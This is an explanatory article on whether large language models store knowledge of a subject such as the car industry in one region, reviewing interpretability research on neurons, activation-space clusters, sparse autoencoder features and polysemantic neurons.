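# Does a language model keep its knowledge of a subject, such as the car industry, in one region?

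## What would it mean for a language model to have a region for cars?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. Its abilities, from naming the maker of a car to explaining how a differential works, depend on billions of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training until the predictions are good and then stay fixed. None of the weights is labeled. People often picture the model as a map, with a dense cluster for the car industry in one place and another for medicine elsewhere, so that a question about cars activates the first but not the second. If this picture were right, one could inspect the car cluster, repair it, cut it out, or switch off everything else in the hope of cleaner answers.

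A "region" for cars can mean different things. One is a neighbourhood in the model's activation space. While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number. In a car region of this space, texts about gearboxes and texts about dealerships would land close together, while texts about kidney disease would land somewhere else. "Region" can also mean a set of units or weights that holds what the model has learned about cars. In some models, the builders divided the feed-forward part into blocks, known as experts, so the car region might be one whole block. A model could easily have a neighbourhood for cars without having separate units or weights for them, because the same units and weights can produce clearly different activations for different subjects.

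No published study seems to have mapped a region for cars, and studies that look for subject regions mostly use subjects as broad as those taught in school. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) covers biology, physics, chemistry, mathematics, computer science and geography. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) uses broader groups, one of which combines history, law, philosophy and economics. Cars are also harder to look for because the car industry draws on all of these subjects. Combustion involves chemistry, product recalls involve law, and plant closures involve economics and geography. Evidence about biology or law therefore applies to cars only by analogy, and a car region, if there is one, might consist largely of parts that other subjects also use.

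### From "Golf" to an answer

A good model should continue the prompt "The company that makes the Golf is" with "Volkswagen". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta). Each layer takes a token's vector as input and adds something to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token, "is", into a score for each possible next token.

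Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, write one layer as two additions. In slightly simplified notation, for the vector $x$ at some token in layer $\ell$,

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell ,$$

where $a_\ell$ comes from attention and $m_\ell$ from the feed-forward layer, which takes $x_\ell + a_\ell$ as its input.

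Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a weight and a value vector for the current token and each token before it. Each token contributes its value vector multiplied by its weight, and *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) uses these contributions to break down the signal at the point of recall by head and source token. The feed-forward layer, often called the MLP, processes each token's vector separately.

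Hochman and colleagues summarise earlier research that describes the recall of a fact in stages. Attention in the early layers first gathers a name that spans several tokens into its last token. Feed-forward layers then add attributes of the named thing to the vector at that position. Later, attention at the end of the prompt retrieves the attribute that the question asks for. In the example, the vector at "Golf" would pick up attributes such as "car", "hatchback" and "Volkswagen", and the vector at "is" would collect the maker. The token "Golf" could also mean the sport, but the words "company that makes" come earlier in the prompt, so attention can add information from them to the vector before most of the attributes arrive.

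The stages are simplified, and models differ in the details. "Golf" may well be a single token, which would leave no separate pieces of the name to gather. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that for one-token names, the causal effect on the answer rises at the token right after the name in every model it tests. In the Golf prompt, that token would be "is". So even for one fact in one short sentence, a location has two coordinates, the layer and the token.

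### What a single neuron contributes

The feed-forward layers are where most of the search for stored knowledge has taken place. Many current open models, including the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, use a gated version. With $x$ now standing for the normalised vector that enters the layer,

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_G)\odot xW_U\big)\,W_D .$$

The layer multiplies $x$ by two weight matrices, $W_G$ and $W_U$. It passes the first result through SiLU, a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns strongly negative ones into nearly zero. It then multiplies SiLU's output by the second result, entry by entry ($\odot$), and applies a third matrix, $W_D$.

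Written like that, the layer looks like one indivisible operation. It isn't. As *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) points out, the output splits into separate contributions from individual neurons:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i(x)\, w^{\text{out}}_i , \qquad a_i(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(w^{\text{gate}}_i\cdot x)\,(w^{\text{in}}_i\cdot x).$$

Here $m$ is the number of neurons in the layer. Each neuron has an output vector $w^{\text{out}}_i$, which is the same for every text, and an activation $a_i(x)$, a single number that varies with the text. The layer's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

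Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, stress that a gated neuron reads two directions and can subtract as well as add. In an invented example, if the gate product is 3 and the other product is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times its output vector to the residual stream. If the other product is −2 instead, the neuron subtracts the same amount. If the gate product is −6 and the other product is 2, the activation is about −0.03, and the neuron has practically no effect. Gerstner and Schütze also compared what neurons read with what they write in twelve models. In early and middle layers, neurons tend to add more of a direction that is already present, while in later layers they tend more towards removing it. They suggest that the neurons in early and middle layers do much of the enriching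 that gives a vector, such as the one at "Golf", its attributes. This is a plausible interpretation of the weights.

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, so the sum has 352,256 terms. The three models in *Decodable But Not Detachable* have between 229,376 and 458,752 neurons. In the machinery sense, "a region for cars" most naturally means the subset of neurons that supply automotive content when it is needed. A neuron with zero activation adds nothing to the sum, so a neuron that matters only for contract law does no harm to an answer about the Golf as long as its activation stays near zero. Features of other subjects can disturb the computation when they become active, an effect known as interference.

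Researchers usually start from the feature, a direction in activation space that stands for one concept, such as "German car brand". A feature may line up with a single neuron or be spread across thousands. One reason to expect features to be spread out is that a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more if the directions may overlap a little. Storing more features than there are dimensions by letting them overlap is called superposition. Under superposition, one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it polysemantic. How common such neurons are has to be measured.

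A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$z = \phi(hW_{\text{enc}}^{\top}+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = zW_{\text{dec}}^{\top}+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the total size of the entries of $z$. The penalty drives most entries to zero, leaving a short list of active features. In the same model and on the same text, a subject such as cars could look scattered over neurons but compact in SAE features, so any claim to have found a region should specify the units.

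### Why neighbours within a layer mean nothing

For an ordinary language model, it is meaningless to say that the car neurons sit side by side, though this is also part of the everyday picture of a region.

The reason is the sum above. Take neuron 17 and neuron 9,000 of some layer and exchange them, moving each one's two reading vectors and its output vector along with it. The same terms now appear in a different order, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes the argument for a plain layer in one line: for any reordering $\pi$ of the neurons,

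$$\sum_{j} a_{\pi(j)}\,\sigma(w_{\pi(j)}^{\top}x+b_{\pi(j)}) = \sum_{j} a_j\,\sigma(w_j^{\top}x+b_j),$$

where $a_j$ is the output vector, $w_j$ the input vector and $b_j$ a constant. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves the same for gated layers. A layer with 11,008 neurons can be in any of 11,008 factorial orders, and every one of them is the same model as far as any user could ever tell. Sweeney draws the consequence for published lists of "knowledge neurons": the index numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of order. The entries of an SAE's dictionary are in the same position.

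The axes of the residual stream can also be relabelled without changing the model's outputs. Sweeney tested this by relabelling the axes at random in seven models and adjusting the weights to match. No output score changed by more than about 0.00013, which is rounding error. In a related test, steering a model by adding a vector to its activations worked just as well after the relabelling, although the ten most prominent coordinates before and after had no index in common.

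Within one saved copy of a model, an index number still identifies a specific component, such as "neuron 17 of layer 12". The numbering also tends to survive further training. Sweeney found that models descended from the same base mostly keep their residual coordinates in the positions they inherited. In two models trained separately, components with the same number don't correspond to each other.

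This undercuts one well-known piece of evidence for regions. Chen and colleagues plotted the neurons they had found for each school subject on a heatmap of Llama-2-7B, with a row for each of the 32 layers and a column for each of the 11,008 neurons in a layer. They reported visible localised regions in the middle layers, which they compared to functional areas of the brain. A neuron's vertical position on the map shows its layer, but its horizontal position is arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons within each layer would break up the patches or move them without changing the model's answers. The map can therefore show only that neurons relevant to a subject are more frequent at some depths. Chen and colleagues' tests of whether they picked the right neurons do not rely on the map.

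The brain comparison fails because cortex has a spatial layout and a feed-forward layer doesn't, but researchers can add one. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, gave the units of a language model positions on a two-dimensional sheet and added a term to the training objective that favoured similar responses in neighbouring units. The units formed clusters that corresponded to interpretable groupings of text. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, fine-tuned a model for text, images and sound twice on identical data, once with the spatial term and once without, and looked for units selective for categories such as faces, voices and sentences. Both versions had similar numbers of selective units, with selectivity of similar strength. These units formed large contiguous patches in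 the version trained with the spatial term, but were scattered in what the paper calls a "salt-and-pepper" pattern in the other. The difference in clustering was much smaller for the language and reasoning tests than for sight and hearing, which AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute to having trained the sheet on audiovisual input.

So selectivity arises without any spatial layout, and the layout appears when a model is trained for it. Heatmaps can be slightly misleading, because in the same experiment the few small patches in the version without the spatial term came mainly from smoothing the map.

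Without adjacency, we can still describe where neurons are in two ways. The first is by depth, because layers run in sequence and swapping layer 3 with layer 30 would change the model. The second is by membership of a set, such as a particular 500 neurons, regardless of how they are numbered. Neighbourhoods in activation space also remain meaningful, because reordering the axes doesn't change the distance between any two points.

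In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the builders group neurons in advance. They divide the feed-forward layer into separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. The neurons in an expert are therefore either all used for a token or all skipped. An expert is the closest thing in current architectures to a region with a border, but nothing in the design requires that border to follow subjects. The router selects experts for each token separately, and the tokens in a car review include words like "the" as well as words like "gearbox".

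### Three senses of "localised"

Suppose someone calls 500 of the 352,256 neurons in Llama-2-7B the car region. This could mean three different things, each with its own test.

*Representational* localisation means that the knowledge can be read from a small number of units. Researchers usually test for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, such as whether a text is about cars or which company makes the car it mentions. If the 500 neurons are such a region, a probe that sees only them should do well on texts it wasn't trained on. But that result would show only that the information is available in those neurons. If a probe on 500 randomly chosen neurons does equally well, the information is available everywhere, and the model has no region for cars in this sense.

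In the *causal* sense, a model has a region for cars if changing a few units changes its answers about cars. The standard test is ablation, which means switching units off, usually by setting their activations to zero, and asking the questions again. Ablating the 500 neurons should spoil answers about cars, leave answers about biology and law largely intact, and damage the car answers more than ablating 500 random neurons does. The comparison with other subjects is needed because ablating a neuron that every sentence depends on will also hurt car answers, even though that neuron holds nothing about cars. Researchers can also run the test in reverse, by disrupting the computation, restoring only the chosen units, and checking whether the right answer returns. Ablation tests whether the units are necessary and restoration tests whether they are sufficient, and a set of units may pass one test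 and fail the other.

Knowledge is localised in the *editable* sense if updating few of the model's weights changes it. Suppose an engineer alters only the weights of those 500 neurons so that the model names Toyota as the maker of the Golf. The edit should hold when the question is reworded, and the model's answers about the maker of the Corolla or the capital of France should not change. Even if the edit meets both conditions, it shows only that changing these weights is one way to change the answer. To show that these neurons are special, the engineer would have to try an equally large update elsewhere and get a worse result.

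Any one of these three can easily hold without the others, so a good probe and a successful edit are not weaker and stronger evidence for the same fact. For example, a probe can detect information that later layers never use. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) measured a case outside the school subjects. It compares a model's internal arrangement of demographic groups with real survey data, then intervenes layer by layer to test which parts of that arrangement affect the model's predictions. It found the clearest causal pathway for a type of attribute that the model represents poorly. For the type the model represents most faithfully, no single layer had an effect that remained significant after statistical correction.

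Ablation can also miss units that a model normally uses. For most of the facts they examined, Hochman and colleagues found at least one alternative set of layers that was enough to retrieve the same fact. A model with such a backup may still answer "Volkswagen" after researchers ablate the units that normally produce the answer, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that those units were idle. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) finds that skills, too, are often not perfectly localized to any set of components that one could prune.

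Editing is the least reliable guide to location. Peter Hase and others found in 2023 that the best places to edit a fact are often not the places that localisation methods pick out. Hochman and colleagues explain this by saying that the vector for a name has to pass through several transformations, and an edit can work by intervening at any of them. In the invented case, the 500 neurons might only overwrite "Volkswagen" with "Toyota" late in the computation, while everything the model learned about the Golf stays in place in earlier layers.

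## Do texts and concepts about one subject sit close together inside the model?

Texts and concepts about a broad subject such as mathematics, law or medicine mostly do sit close together inside the model. How close depends on the layer, the prompt and the measure of closeness. Nobody seems to have checked whether the same is true for cars.

Prompts and concepts could each form clusters. At every layer, a prompt is represented by a point in activation space, usually the vector at its last token, and the points for questions about gearboxes might be close together. A concept such as "gearbox" corresponds to a direction, and the directions for "gearbox", "clutch" and "dealership" might be at small angles to one another. Prompts could cluster even if concepts don't, and most studies look at only one of the two.

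### The trace that a question leaves

Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, a study mostly from Microsoft, fed 5,000 questions to each of four models: Gemma-2B, Phi-3-mini, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 school and professional subjects, and fell into four groups: mathematics, biomedicine, law and humanities. At each layer $\ell$, the researchers took the vector at the last token and measured how widely its $d$ entries $A_{j,\ell}$ spread around their mean $\mu_\ell$. For a single question,

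$$\sigma_\ell^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big(A_{j,\ell}-\mu_\ell\big)^2 .$$

Each question thus produces a curve with one value of $\sigma$ per layer. The study treats this curve as the trace of the question's subject. Questions on the same subject had similar traces, even when they came from other datasets. In Phi-3-mini, rewording the instructions shifted the traces in the early layers, especially for law, but had little effect from layer 16 onwards. Fine-tuning barely changed the traces.

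A trace measures the spread of an activation's values at each depth, but not the activation's location. For example, the vectors (3, −3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, −3) have the same spread but lie at right angles to each other. Questions on one subject can therefore have similar traces without their activations being close together. The traces of mathematics and biomedicine were also similar, which is hard to explain by meaning. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues warn that the clusters may not carry over to other datasets with the same subject label.

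They also trained a small classifier on the models' hidden states and used it to send each question to one of three versions of Phi-3-mini: one tuned for mathematics, one tuned for medicine and the original. Average accuracy over six test sets rose from 0.352 to 0.395, a gain of 12.3% over always using the version assigned to the subject. This gain reflects better choices between models. It doesn't tell us how well the hidden states separate subjects, because nearly all of it comes from two sets of maths problems. A classifier that recognised every one of those problems as mathematics would have sent them all to the maths version and scored exactly the same as the baseline, so this one must have done better by sending some of them elsewhere.

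### What a dense cluster is

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), Doimo, Serra and colleagues studied position rather than spread. Their method also gives "dense cluster" an exact meaning.

They took 9,181 MMLU questions, with at most 200 per subject, and recorded the vector at the last token in every layer. To estimate the density around a point, they drew a ball that reached its $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k=16$, and computed

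$$\rho_i = \frac{k}{N V_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of points and $V_i$ the volume of the ball. A volume in thousands of dimensions would be useless here, so they first estimated how many dimensions the points really fill, which was between 4 and 22, and used that number instead.

A point is a peak if it is denser than all of its 16 nearest neighbours and is not among the 16 nearest neighbours of a denser point. Every other point joins the cluster of its nearest denser neighbour. Two clusters meet at a saddle, the densest point on their shared border. If a peak is not significantly denser than the saddle, the algorithm merges the two clusters, because the dip in density between them could be a sampling accident. The researchers don't choose the number of clusters in advance.

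To compare the clusters with the 57 subjects, Doimo and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which looks at every pair of questions:

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{a+b-n_c}{a+b+c+d-n_c}.$$

Here $a$ counts the pairs that share both a cluster and a subject, $b$ the pairs that share neither, and $c$ and $d$ the pairs on which the two groupings disagree. The term $n_c$ is the agreement expected by chance. A perfect match scores 1 and a random one about 0. When five worked examples preceded each question, the match was high in early layers:

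| Model | Highest ARI | Clusters with over 80% of points from one subject |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 0.82 | 75 of 77 (layer 4) |
| Llama3-70b | 0.72 | 53 of 69 (layer 7) |
| Mistral-7b | 0.63 | 43 of 53 (layer 5) |

Related subjects also had neighbouring hills. In Llama3-8b, medicine was near biology, and physics was near chemistry and mathematics. This is probably the closest result in the literature to the popular picture of a map with one dense patch per subject.

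Without the worked examples, though, the ARI stayed below 0.27, and some large clusters mixed many subjects. Doimo and colleagues drew the examples from a part of MMLU that holds only five questions per subject, so all the five-example prompts in anatomy presumably contained the same five anatomy questions. This shared text, rather than the shared subject, could explain some of the clustering, particularly since the clustering peaks so early in the network. The lower figure is more relevant to a person who simply asks a model about the Golf.

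Most of the dense clusters also disappear in later layers. When the prompt included examples, Llama3-8b had 60 to 70 clusters in its first half and only 10 to 20 after layer 16. Doimo and colleagues attribute this to the model having to output A, B, C or D, which makes points with the same answer start to gather. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the subject traces, which became stable at about the same depth in Phi-3-mini. A measure such as a classifier can separate two groups of points even when the space between them isn't sparse enough to make them distinct clusters.

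### The same wiring for every subject, slightly adjusted

It might also be possible to identify a text's subject from which of the model's units rise and fall together. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The paper's "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, 896 per layer in Qwen2.5-0.5B. As the model reads a question token by token, each coordinate produces a series of values. The researchers computed the correlation between every two series and trained a linear probe on the resulting table to identify which of ten subjects the question belonged to. On average, it did 9.39% better than a probe on the activations themselves. Some advantage is expected, because the table has about 400,000 distinct entries and the activation vector has only 896.

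Zheng and colleagues also averaged the tables for each subject, and these averages reveal more than the probe does. Every pair of subjects correlated above 0.9. Mathematics, physics and engineering correlated above 0.98 with one another, and below 0.95 with law. Related subjects are therefore more alike, but the differences are small variations on a pattern that all the subjects share. On ordinary web text, nearly 40 of the 50 most strongly connected coordinates were the same in every sample.

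One exception was coordinate 894 in layer 12. Fixing its value changed the model's outputs on science and engineering questions 3.57 times as much as on social science questions. Zheng and colleagues found it by testing coordinates one by one, so it may be an extreme case, and they call the finding preliminary. If cars are like the ten subjects in this test, the model would use mostly the same coordinates for car questions as for law questions, in a slightly different pattern.

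### Concepts that fire together

To study concepts rather than prompts, researchers usually use SAE features. Each feature has a direction, called its decoder vector. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) asked whether features that tend to be active in the same texts also have similar directions.

They used an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, cut each into at most four blocks of 256 tokens, and noted which features fired in each block, counting a feature as firing if its activation exceeded 1. For two features $i$ and $j$, let $f_i$ and $f_j$ be the number of blocks in which each fired, $f_{ij}$ the number in which both did, and $N$ the number of blocks in all. The phi coefficient condenses these counts into one number:

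$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{N f_{ij} - f_i f_j}{\sqrt{f_i\,(N-f_i)\,f_j\,(N-f_j)}} .$$

It is 0 when the two features coincide exactly as often as chance would have it, and 1 when they always fire together.

In an invented case with 1,000 blocks, a "gearbox" feature fires in 20 and a "dealership" feature in 30. If they fire together in 12 blocks, $\phi$ is about 0.48. If they fire together in only one, roughly what chance would produce, $\phi$ is about 0.02. An algorithm called spectral clustering then divides the features into a chosen number of groups, which Li and colleagues call lobes, so that strongly linked features tend to stay together. Neither $\phi$ nor the clustering uses the features' directions.

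With two lobes, the features split roughly in half, with one half active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three lobes, the prose half divided into features for chat and dialogue and features for long scientific papers.

Li and colleagues then tested in two ways whether features in the same lobe also point in similar directions. They clustered the features again, using only the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, and measured the overlap between the two sets of clusters. The overlap was 954 standard deviations above the level with shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and it was 74 standard deviations more accurate than classifiers given random directions.

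Such figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how close the match is. With 16,000 features, even a loose match would be highly statistically significant. The lobes are also too coarse to show whether knowledge about cars sits in one region, since features for gearboxes and kidneys would probably both belong to the prose half. The three-way split follows the type of document at least as much as the subject, so an engineering paper on engines and a forum thread about the same engines might mainly activate different lobes.

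### Finer groups, and whether they follow subjects

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) grouped SAE features more finely. It linked features by how well the firing of one predicts the firing of the other, kept the strongest one percent of links, and searched the resulting network for communities. It found 814 groups of at least four features. At that level of detail, a group for cars seems quite possible. But the number of groups depends on choices such as how many links to keep, so the "two lobes" and the 814 groups are both partly products of the settings.

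Finer groups need not follow subjects, either. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) used SAE activations to cluster the problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset, and compared the clusters with the dataset's topic labels. The two groupings matched hardly better than chance (ARI 0.0394). On average, the most common topic in a cluster covered only about 11% of its problems. Some clusters leaned towards a topic, such as group theory or integration, but they also differed in the length of the solutions, the density of symbols and whether the problem asked for a proof. By analogy, car texts might cluster more readily by type, such as reviews, repair manuals and earnings reports, than by topic, such as engines, safety and sales.

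Researchers can instead start from the subject and collect its features. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve did this for biology in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026), using an SAE with about 65,000 features on layer 20 of a Gemma model. They ran a biology textbook through the model, as well as history and geology textbooks for contrast. They shortlisted features that were well represented in the biology text, more typical of it than of the other two books, or concentrated in particular chapters. They then examined example passages for each shortlisted feature and kept it only if the passages showed a distinctive biological concept. Finally, they linked the remaining features that occurred in the same sentences.

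The resulting map grouped material by chapter and showed finer structure within chapters. But chapter boundaries had already influenced the shortlisting, so some of this structure came from the selection process. The filter also set the region's border, and it would produce a list of biology features whether or not the model keeps them apart from the rest. Even so, this procedure is the closest thing to a method for mapping automotive features. It would require a textbook on cars and contrast texts similar enough to make the test hard, such as texts on aircraft or household appliances.

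### Firing together without pointing the same way

Li and colleagues found that co-firing and direction agree at a coarse scale. At a fine scale, the two can disagree. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined layer 19 of Llama3.1-8B, where concepts with a natural order, such as days of the week or temperatures, lie along curves. SAEs tended to split each curve across many partly redundant features, each active on one stretch. The researchers took the top three features for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and tested five ways of grouping them by concept. Measures based on which features fire together, or conspicuously do not, worked best, while comparing decoder directions failed.

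This is because neighbouring pieces of a curve need not point the same way. Something similar could happen with cars. If one feature stood for cars of the 1970s and another for cars of the 1990s, they might seldom fire on the same token and have quite different directions, although both belong to the subject. The comparison is small, with nine features from three concepts, but it shows that features can belong together without pointing in similar directions.

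*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) likewise found families of features in GPT-2 small that clustering by direction missed. It compared features by the words that tend to surround their strong activations. The families were things like punctuation patterns, scripts and code templates, not subjects.

One can easily test whether a given set of features forms a tight bundle. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) took features for informal language that recur across languages, computed the average cosine similarity within the set, and divided it by the average absolute similarity to 1,000 random features. The random features had almost no similarity to one another, about 0.001, while the informal-language features formed a visibly denser group. Computing the same ratio for a list of car features would take minutes and would test whether they form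 a dense region of directions. Given the result of Bhalla and colleagues, a low ratio would not prove that the features are unrelated.

### Why related concepts end up as neighbours

Li and colleagues left open why the structure forms. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer an explanation that requires no filing system inside the model. They start from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific, and from the statistic

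$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other in text and $P_iP_j$ is what it would be if they were independent. On average, $M$ falls off roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the tree. With their fitted curve for a small taxonomy of organisms, words one step apart appear together about 1.8 times as often as chance would predict, words two steps apart about 1.2 times, and words four steps apart hardly more than chance.

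Nava and Wyart prove that if $M$ depends only on this distance and decreases as the distance grows, the main axes of the resulting word vectors separate broad branches first and finer ones later. In the organism example, one axis separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They confirm the pattern in word2vec, a simple method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence, and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, which the model uses to score possible next tokens.

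If this carries over to cars, "clutch" and "gearbox" would sit close together because people write about them in the same passages. This would happen even in a model with no special place for automotive knowledge, such as word2vec, which has no layers to keep one in. The theorem may also explain why researchers find a code and mathematics lobe so easily. Broad divisions account for the most variation, and a subject as narrow as cars would show up only on later, weaker axes. The explanation may be incomplete for the internal layers of a language model, which do much more than word2vec does.

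### Two "automotive" features in GPT-2 small

Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, includes one described as "mentions of the automotive industry" from layer 5 of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. The feature fires on 0.014% of tokens, or about one in 7,000. The tokens whose scores it raises most are "otive" (1.41), "obiles" (1.40), "obile" (1.32) and "obil" (1.04), followed by "agically", "merce", "atically", "aton", "agy" and "ated".

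Eight of these ten endings complete a word, or part of one, that begins with "autom", such as automotive, automobiles, automatically, automaton, automated and automagically. Half of those eight have nothing to do with cars. The feature most likely fires on the fragment "autom" and helps the model finish the word. This is an inference, because the page shows no example texts, but it would be simple to check. A feature for the car industry should fire in a paragraph about gearboxes and dealerships that never uses the word "automotive", and it should not fire when a software manual contains "automatically" split after "autom".

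Another feature, number 1612 in layer 4, looks more promising. Neuronpedia describes it as "words related to automotive industry or vehicles", and it fires on 0.107% of tokens, nearly eight times as often as the previous feature. Its top tokens include "Benz", "dealership", "illac" (as in Cadillac), "motorcycles", "racing", "manufacturer" and "wagen". Some of these are word endings too, but they share a subject, and no single fragment could precede them all.

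Even this feature holds very little knowledge of the industry. It raises "Benz", "illac" and "wagen" together, so it cannot determine by itself which company makes the Golf. It works more like a marker that the text is about vehicles, and other parts of the model would have to supply the facts. The token lists show only the feature's direct effect on the output, and later layers may use the marker in other ways. The descriptions can also be wrong, since language models write them automatically. The description for "autom", for example, named a subject, but the tokens suggest a spelling pattern.

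### Would a network that has learned nothing look the same?

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raise a more general doubt about SAE features as evidence in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They then had a language model write a description of each sampled feature and tested whether the description predicted where the feature fired. In many settings, especially for the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. When they instead gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

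A random network can do this because it still processes the same word in a similar way each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "gearbox" even though the network has learned nothing about gearboxes. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, later layers have features that respond to a wider range of tokens. The "autom" feature is therefore weak evidence of learning, since a random network could produce something like it. The vehicle feature is stronger evidence because it responds to a mix of brands and whole words.

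The same doubt applies to clusters of features. "Gearbox" and "clutch" occur in the same documents, so single-word features for them would fire together even in a random network. Firing together may therefore reflect how people write rather than anything about the model. The features' directions are more informative, because random weights wouldn't tend to make the directions for "gearbox" and "clutch" similar unless the network kept its trained word vectors, as one version in the experiment did. Li and colleagues compared their lobes with shuffled labels and random directions, which rules out chance. They didn't compare them with an SAE from an untrained network, a comparison that would show how much of the lobes comes from training.

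A cluster could pass all these checks even if the model never uses it. There is some evidence that models do use clusters for small families of concepts. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in Llama3.1-8B step by step from the average position for "Wednesday" to the average position for "Thursday", and the probabilities of the related outputs changed smoothly. The evidence is less encouraging for whole subjects. *Decodable But Not Detachable* is named for the gap between reading a subject inside the model and separating it from the rest. To show that the model uses a car cluster, researchers would have to move a prompt into or out of it and see whether the model's answers about cars change.

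## Does a single neuron serve a single subject, and where is a single fact kept?

Even if texts about cars sit close together in activation space, a language model has a car region made of neurons only if those neurons work mainly on cars and facts such as who makes the Golf depend on them. Researchers disagree about how specialised neurons are. The dispute goes back to a neuron in an image model that responded to cars.

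### The neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, has a neuron that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. The explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* describes how researchers tested whether neurons like this one respond to an overlooked property that the different pictures share, such as sleekness. If the neuron detected sleekness, images generated to excite it should also show snakes and ferrets, but they showed only cats and cars.

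Most researchers attribute such neurons to superposition, in which "cat" and "car" are each spread over several shared neurons. This does little harm as long as the two features seldom interfere with each other. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), these neurons seriously hindered the original attempt to explain the network neuron by neuron. The paper found that sparse autoencoders could split some of them into cleaner features.

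If superposition is the cause, a car region made of neurons is unlikely. The network could have paired "car" with almost anything, so a neuron that matters for gearboxes might matter just as much for sonnets, and studying what it does with gearboxes wouldn't reveal this.

Cammarata, who helped develop the original reading, retracted it in October 2026. The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its main examples. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) gives the new explanation that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars. In another famous case, a circuit in the same network, a car detector seemed to spread its output over a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, thought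 the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

The essay also makes a more general argument from a retraining experiment. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that researchers had since introduced for other reasons, and 99 to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. Since the network had no more room than before, this suggests that the original neurons were hard to interpret because the design trained badly.

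Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broad concepts, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, and in larger versions these split into neurons for specific cars. Superposition predicts instead that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated concepts. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarizes two more observations from the essay: layers restricted to very few neurons still seemed interpretable, and SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons.

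Cammarata calls what remains "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and develops others from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the end result would call the neuron polysemantic.

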